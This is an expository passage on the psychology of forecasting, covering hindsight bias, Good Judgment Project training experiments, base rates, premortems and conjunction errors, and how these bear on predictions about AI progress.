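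FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the original experiments and two failures. The successful one had 890 participants and repeated the version in which people try to ignore the ending. A 2025 paper on one of the failures concluded that the original result does not replicate well. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other studies, so the effect is probably real, but 10.8 points may not be a reliable estimate of its size.

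Fischhoff also asked students how much each detail in the account had mattered. On a seven-point scale, those who had read that the British won rated the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78, while those who had read that the Gurkas won rated it 4.11. Someone applying the knowledge test similarly reads papers from 1933 and decides which ones pointed to the answer. Knowing that reactors work, they will tend to find the chain reaction already implied in the physics that Rutherford had, and will call his error a failure of nerve.

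Hindsight bias was also stronger for less likely outcomes. In one account of a near-riot in Atlanta, students who weren't told the outcome gave one ending a probability of 11.2%, while students who thought it had happened gave it 30.6%. Breakthroughs are almost by definition unlikely, so hindsight probably distorts the sorting of forecasts most in cases that belong under failure of imagination. A high kappa would not reveal the problem, since two coders who both know the outcome may be biased in the same direction.

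Psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs suggest countering hindsight bias by explaining how outcomes that didn't happen could have happened (Kellogg School of Management, 2012). A coder judging Rutherford would write down how uranium might have released too few neutrons to keep a reaction going. Researchers could also measure the bias with Fischhoff's design. They would tell half the coders that an obscure old denial proved right and the other half that it proved wrong, then compare how often each half decides that the decisive facts were in print. This can't be done with Newcomb's denial, because coders already know that aeroplanes fly.

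### Training in probability and in scenarios

The best experiment on remedies comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. In the first year, the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to groups that differed in training and in whether people worked alone. A third of the groups got no training, and the others got one of two modules that each took about 45 minutes.

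The probability module resembles Clarke's remedy for failures of nerve. It taught people to look up how often similar events had happened (the base rate), average several estimates, extrapolate quantities over time and watch for overconfidence. The scenario module is closer to his remedy for failures of imagination. It taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees.

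Everyone then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The researchers scored the forecasts with the original Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). On yes-or-no questions, it is exactly double the simpler version.

| First-year group | Forecasts in first week | In middle two weeks | In last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
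| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In a team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Across all the groups, both kinds of training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training by a small but statistically significant margin. Working in a team helped more than either kind of training.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reanalysed the first year using only people who had answered more than 30 questions, and the difference between the two modules disappeared. Both trained groups averaged 0.38 and the untrained group 0.42, an improvement of about 10%. On a yes-or-no question, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who is always 70% sure scores 0.42, and one who is always 75% sure scores just under 0.38. The gain is modest, but good for less than an hour of training. The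 project merged the two modules from the second year, and trained forecasters still beat untrained ones by 6% to 12%.

The reanalysis is also weak, because trained people tended to answer fewer questions and its cut-off may therefore have removed more of them than of the untrained people. But even the original result gives little support to Clarke's distinction. The scenario module warned against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one, so it also partly addressed too much imagination.

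The researchers measured whether each module improved forecasts in general, not whether it reduced a particular error. Testing for specific effects would require two sets of questions, one that published facts could have answered and one whose answers depended on a later discovery. Clarke's two classes would pass the third criterion if probability training helped mainly with the first set and scenario training mainly with the second. But the knowledge test can sort the questions only after the answers are known, when the people applying it have hindsight bias.

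The tournament also provides a rough error rate for flat denials. When forecasters claimed to be 100% sure during the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, these claims include forecasts that the event had no chance of happening. An error rate of about 30% is very bad for claims of certainty, though much lower than Clarke's Law would predict. These forecasters were also denying that something would happen by a certain date, not that it could ever happen.

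### Base rates and trends

In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used in each written explanation. Only the use of comparison classes, which means asking how often events of the same kind have happened, was associated with significantly better scores. The 580 forecasts that used comparison classes averaged 0.17 on a standardised score, against 0.42 for all forecasts with at least one principle ticked. The 400 that cited "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the principle closest to Clarke's open mind, averaged 0.40, and the effect of citing it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

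Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this isn't an experiment. A question with an obvious comparison class, such as how often a sitting president wins re-election, may be easier to forecast. Remembering that wildcards exist could still help on the rare question that one of them decides.

Evidence for simple extrapolation is stronger. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes Tetlock's earlier, smaller tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003. In that tournament, rules that extended each case's recent trend beat every group of human experts, and formal statistical models did better still. Kokotajlo considers this strong evidence for starting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand. A forecaster may still have to choose between two trends, as with METR's time horizons.

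Base rates can also mislead. One question asked whether a clash between government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, and the organisers counted it. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained individuals 1.31, equivalent to giving the event a constant chance of about 15% and 19% respectively. The training reduced accuracy only slightly here, and a single surprise of this size is hardly a failure of nerve or imagination.

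### Explaining an imagined outcome

Researchers have also tested asking people to suppose that something has already happened and explain why. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. The psychologist Gary Klein based the "premortem" on this result. Team members imagine that their project has failed spectacularly, and each writes down every cause they can think of.

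Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein misreported the finding. Klein wrote that the method improves people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30%, but the 1989 researchers counted the reasons without assessing their quality. Extra reasons would not help a forecaster if they were bad.

Later experiments did look at quality. Gallop and Bischoff put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both measures. They were also better at finding "black swan" risks, the unexpected ones that people had missed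 in the real case on which the exercise was based.

This is the best experimental support for a remedy against failures of imagination, although the 101 participants made up only about twenty teams. Unlike Comte, the teams could also work out the problems, in their case a torpedo's, from what engineers already knew. A premortem helps people think of ideas they could work out from what they already know, which are more like Stanford's unconceived alternatives than Clarke's undiscovered facts.

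The method also lowers confidence. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, and imagining its failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks. Lower confidence helps when people are too sure of a plan, but it would be harmful if they had been right. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports another drawback, that people blamed their imagined failures more on bad luck or the weather than on their own skill or effort.

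Someone tempted to say that AI will never do a certain thing could instead suppose that it is 2040 and a machine has done it, then write down how it happened. This would probably help them think of more ways it could happen. The exercise doesn't show how probable any of them is, and it tends to make all of them feel more probable.

### How detail raises a probability

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because whenever the detailed story happens, the plain one happens too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge the detailed story more probable anyway. At a conference in 1982, they asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two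 superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, which makes the longer story more coherent, and people judge probability partly by how coherent a story is. They also judge it partly by how easily they can imagine the event. Before the 1976 American election, a researcher asked some people to picture Gerald Ford winning and others to picture Jimmy Carter winning. Those who pictured Ford winning thought a Ford victory more likely than the others did.

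Listing the parts of an event has a similar effect. In the 1990s, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate how likely different causes of death were in the United States. Students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When the researchers divided that category into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

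People make the reverse mistake when a part is missing from the list. In 1978 Fischhoff and two colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw the diagram without three of its main branches, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47%, but it was only 14%. This is an experimental version of the failure of imagination, because people hardly noticed the missing causes, even though these were ordinary ones such as a faulty ignition.

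A forecaster who lists no routes to an outcome will probably give too little weight to those she has not thought of, but listing many may lead her to give them too much. Tetlock describes the second problem in *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, and they raised the probability of each scenario as they imagined it, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The flexible thinkers who had forecast best elsewhere in his study were the most prone to this because they were more open to each scenario.

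### Five routes to one forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, an AI system will have run an online shop for a full year without human help. To guard against a failure of imagination, she lists five ways it could happen and estimates the chance that each will be the first to succeed.

| Route that succeeds first | Her estimate | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
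| Larger versions of today's language models | 12% | 7.5% |
| Better training by trial and reward | 10% | 6.3% |
| Teams of models that check one another's work | 8% | 5.0% |
| Models that learn from video | 5% | 3.1% |
| A method nobody has proposed yet | 5% | 3.1% |
| Total | 40% | 25% |

Only one route can be first, so her estimates for the five routes should add up to her original 20%. They add up to 40%, and she still puts the chance that it won't happen at 80%, so her probabilities total 120%. The simplest fix is to divide them all by 1.2, which raises her estimate of success from 20% to 33%.

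But she has listed separate routes to success and treated failure as a single outcome, which favours success. So she also lists five ways it could fail: the system makes mistakes over long periods (40%), banks or regulators insist on a human (25%), nobody bothers to run the trial for a year (20%), developers slow down (15%), or something else goes wrong (20%). These add up to 120%, and all ten estimates add up to 160%. Dividing each estimate by 1.6 gives the last column of the table and a total of 25% for success.

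Rescaling makes the figures coherent but can't make them accurate. The answer fell from 33% to 25% only because she divided the other side as finely. She could instead set the total from the record of similar dated predictions, then divide it among the routes. If one in five such predictions has come true, the routes get 6%, 5%, 4%, 2.5% and 2.5%. She should raise the total only if the list reminded her of a route she had left out, not because the routes sound convincing once written down.

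The estimates can be added only if each is the chance that its route gets there first. If 12% instead means the chance that larger models will be able to do it by 2030, whether or not something else does it first, more than one route could succeed. The total could then be anything from 12%, if the other routes work only when that one does, to 40%, if no two routes both work. Her original 20% falls in that range, so it would have been coherent.

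### Experiments on AI forecasts

Few experiments have used questions about AI itself. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and argument. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the discussion caused the small drop. Nobody yet knows which side is wrong, or which of Clarke's two errors it is making.

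In an experiment published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether help from AI made 991 people more accurate forecasters. Some could consult a language model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult a model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than people who had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The superforecaster model helped more than the overconfident one only when the researchers left out one unusual question, which they decided to do after seeing the data. The instructions therefore mattered less than access to a capable model. The questions were about the near future, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of AI decades ahead.

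The main reason for caution about the Good Judgment Project is also its short time horizon. Most of its questions closed within a year, and Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem fairly predictable up to about two years out and much less so at five or ten. The organisers also chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. This excluded most claims that an expert would call impossible, which are the ones Clarke cared about. Kokotajlo still expects the skills to transfer, because people who were accurate on some questions tended to be accurate on quite different ones.

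The student samples are less of a worry for hindsight bias and the effects of detail, since professional forecasters also made the conjunction error. They are more of a worry for training, which probably depends on feedback. Mellers and colleagues compare their forecasters with meteorologists and expert bridge players, who judge probabilities well after repeated, clear feedback on whether they were right. Breaking a forecast about AI in 2050 into yearly questions would give some feedback, but mostly on the pace of known trends and very little on discoveries that nobody has made.
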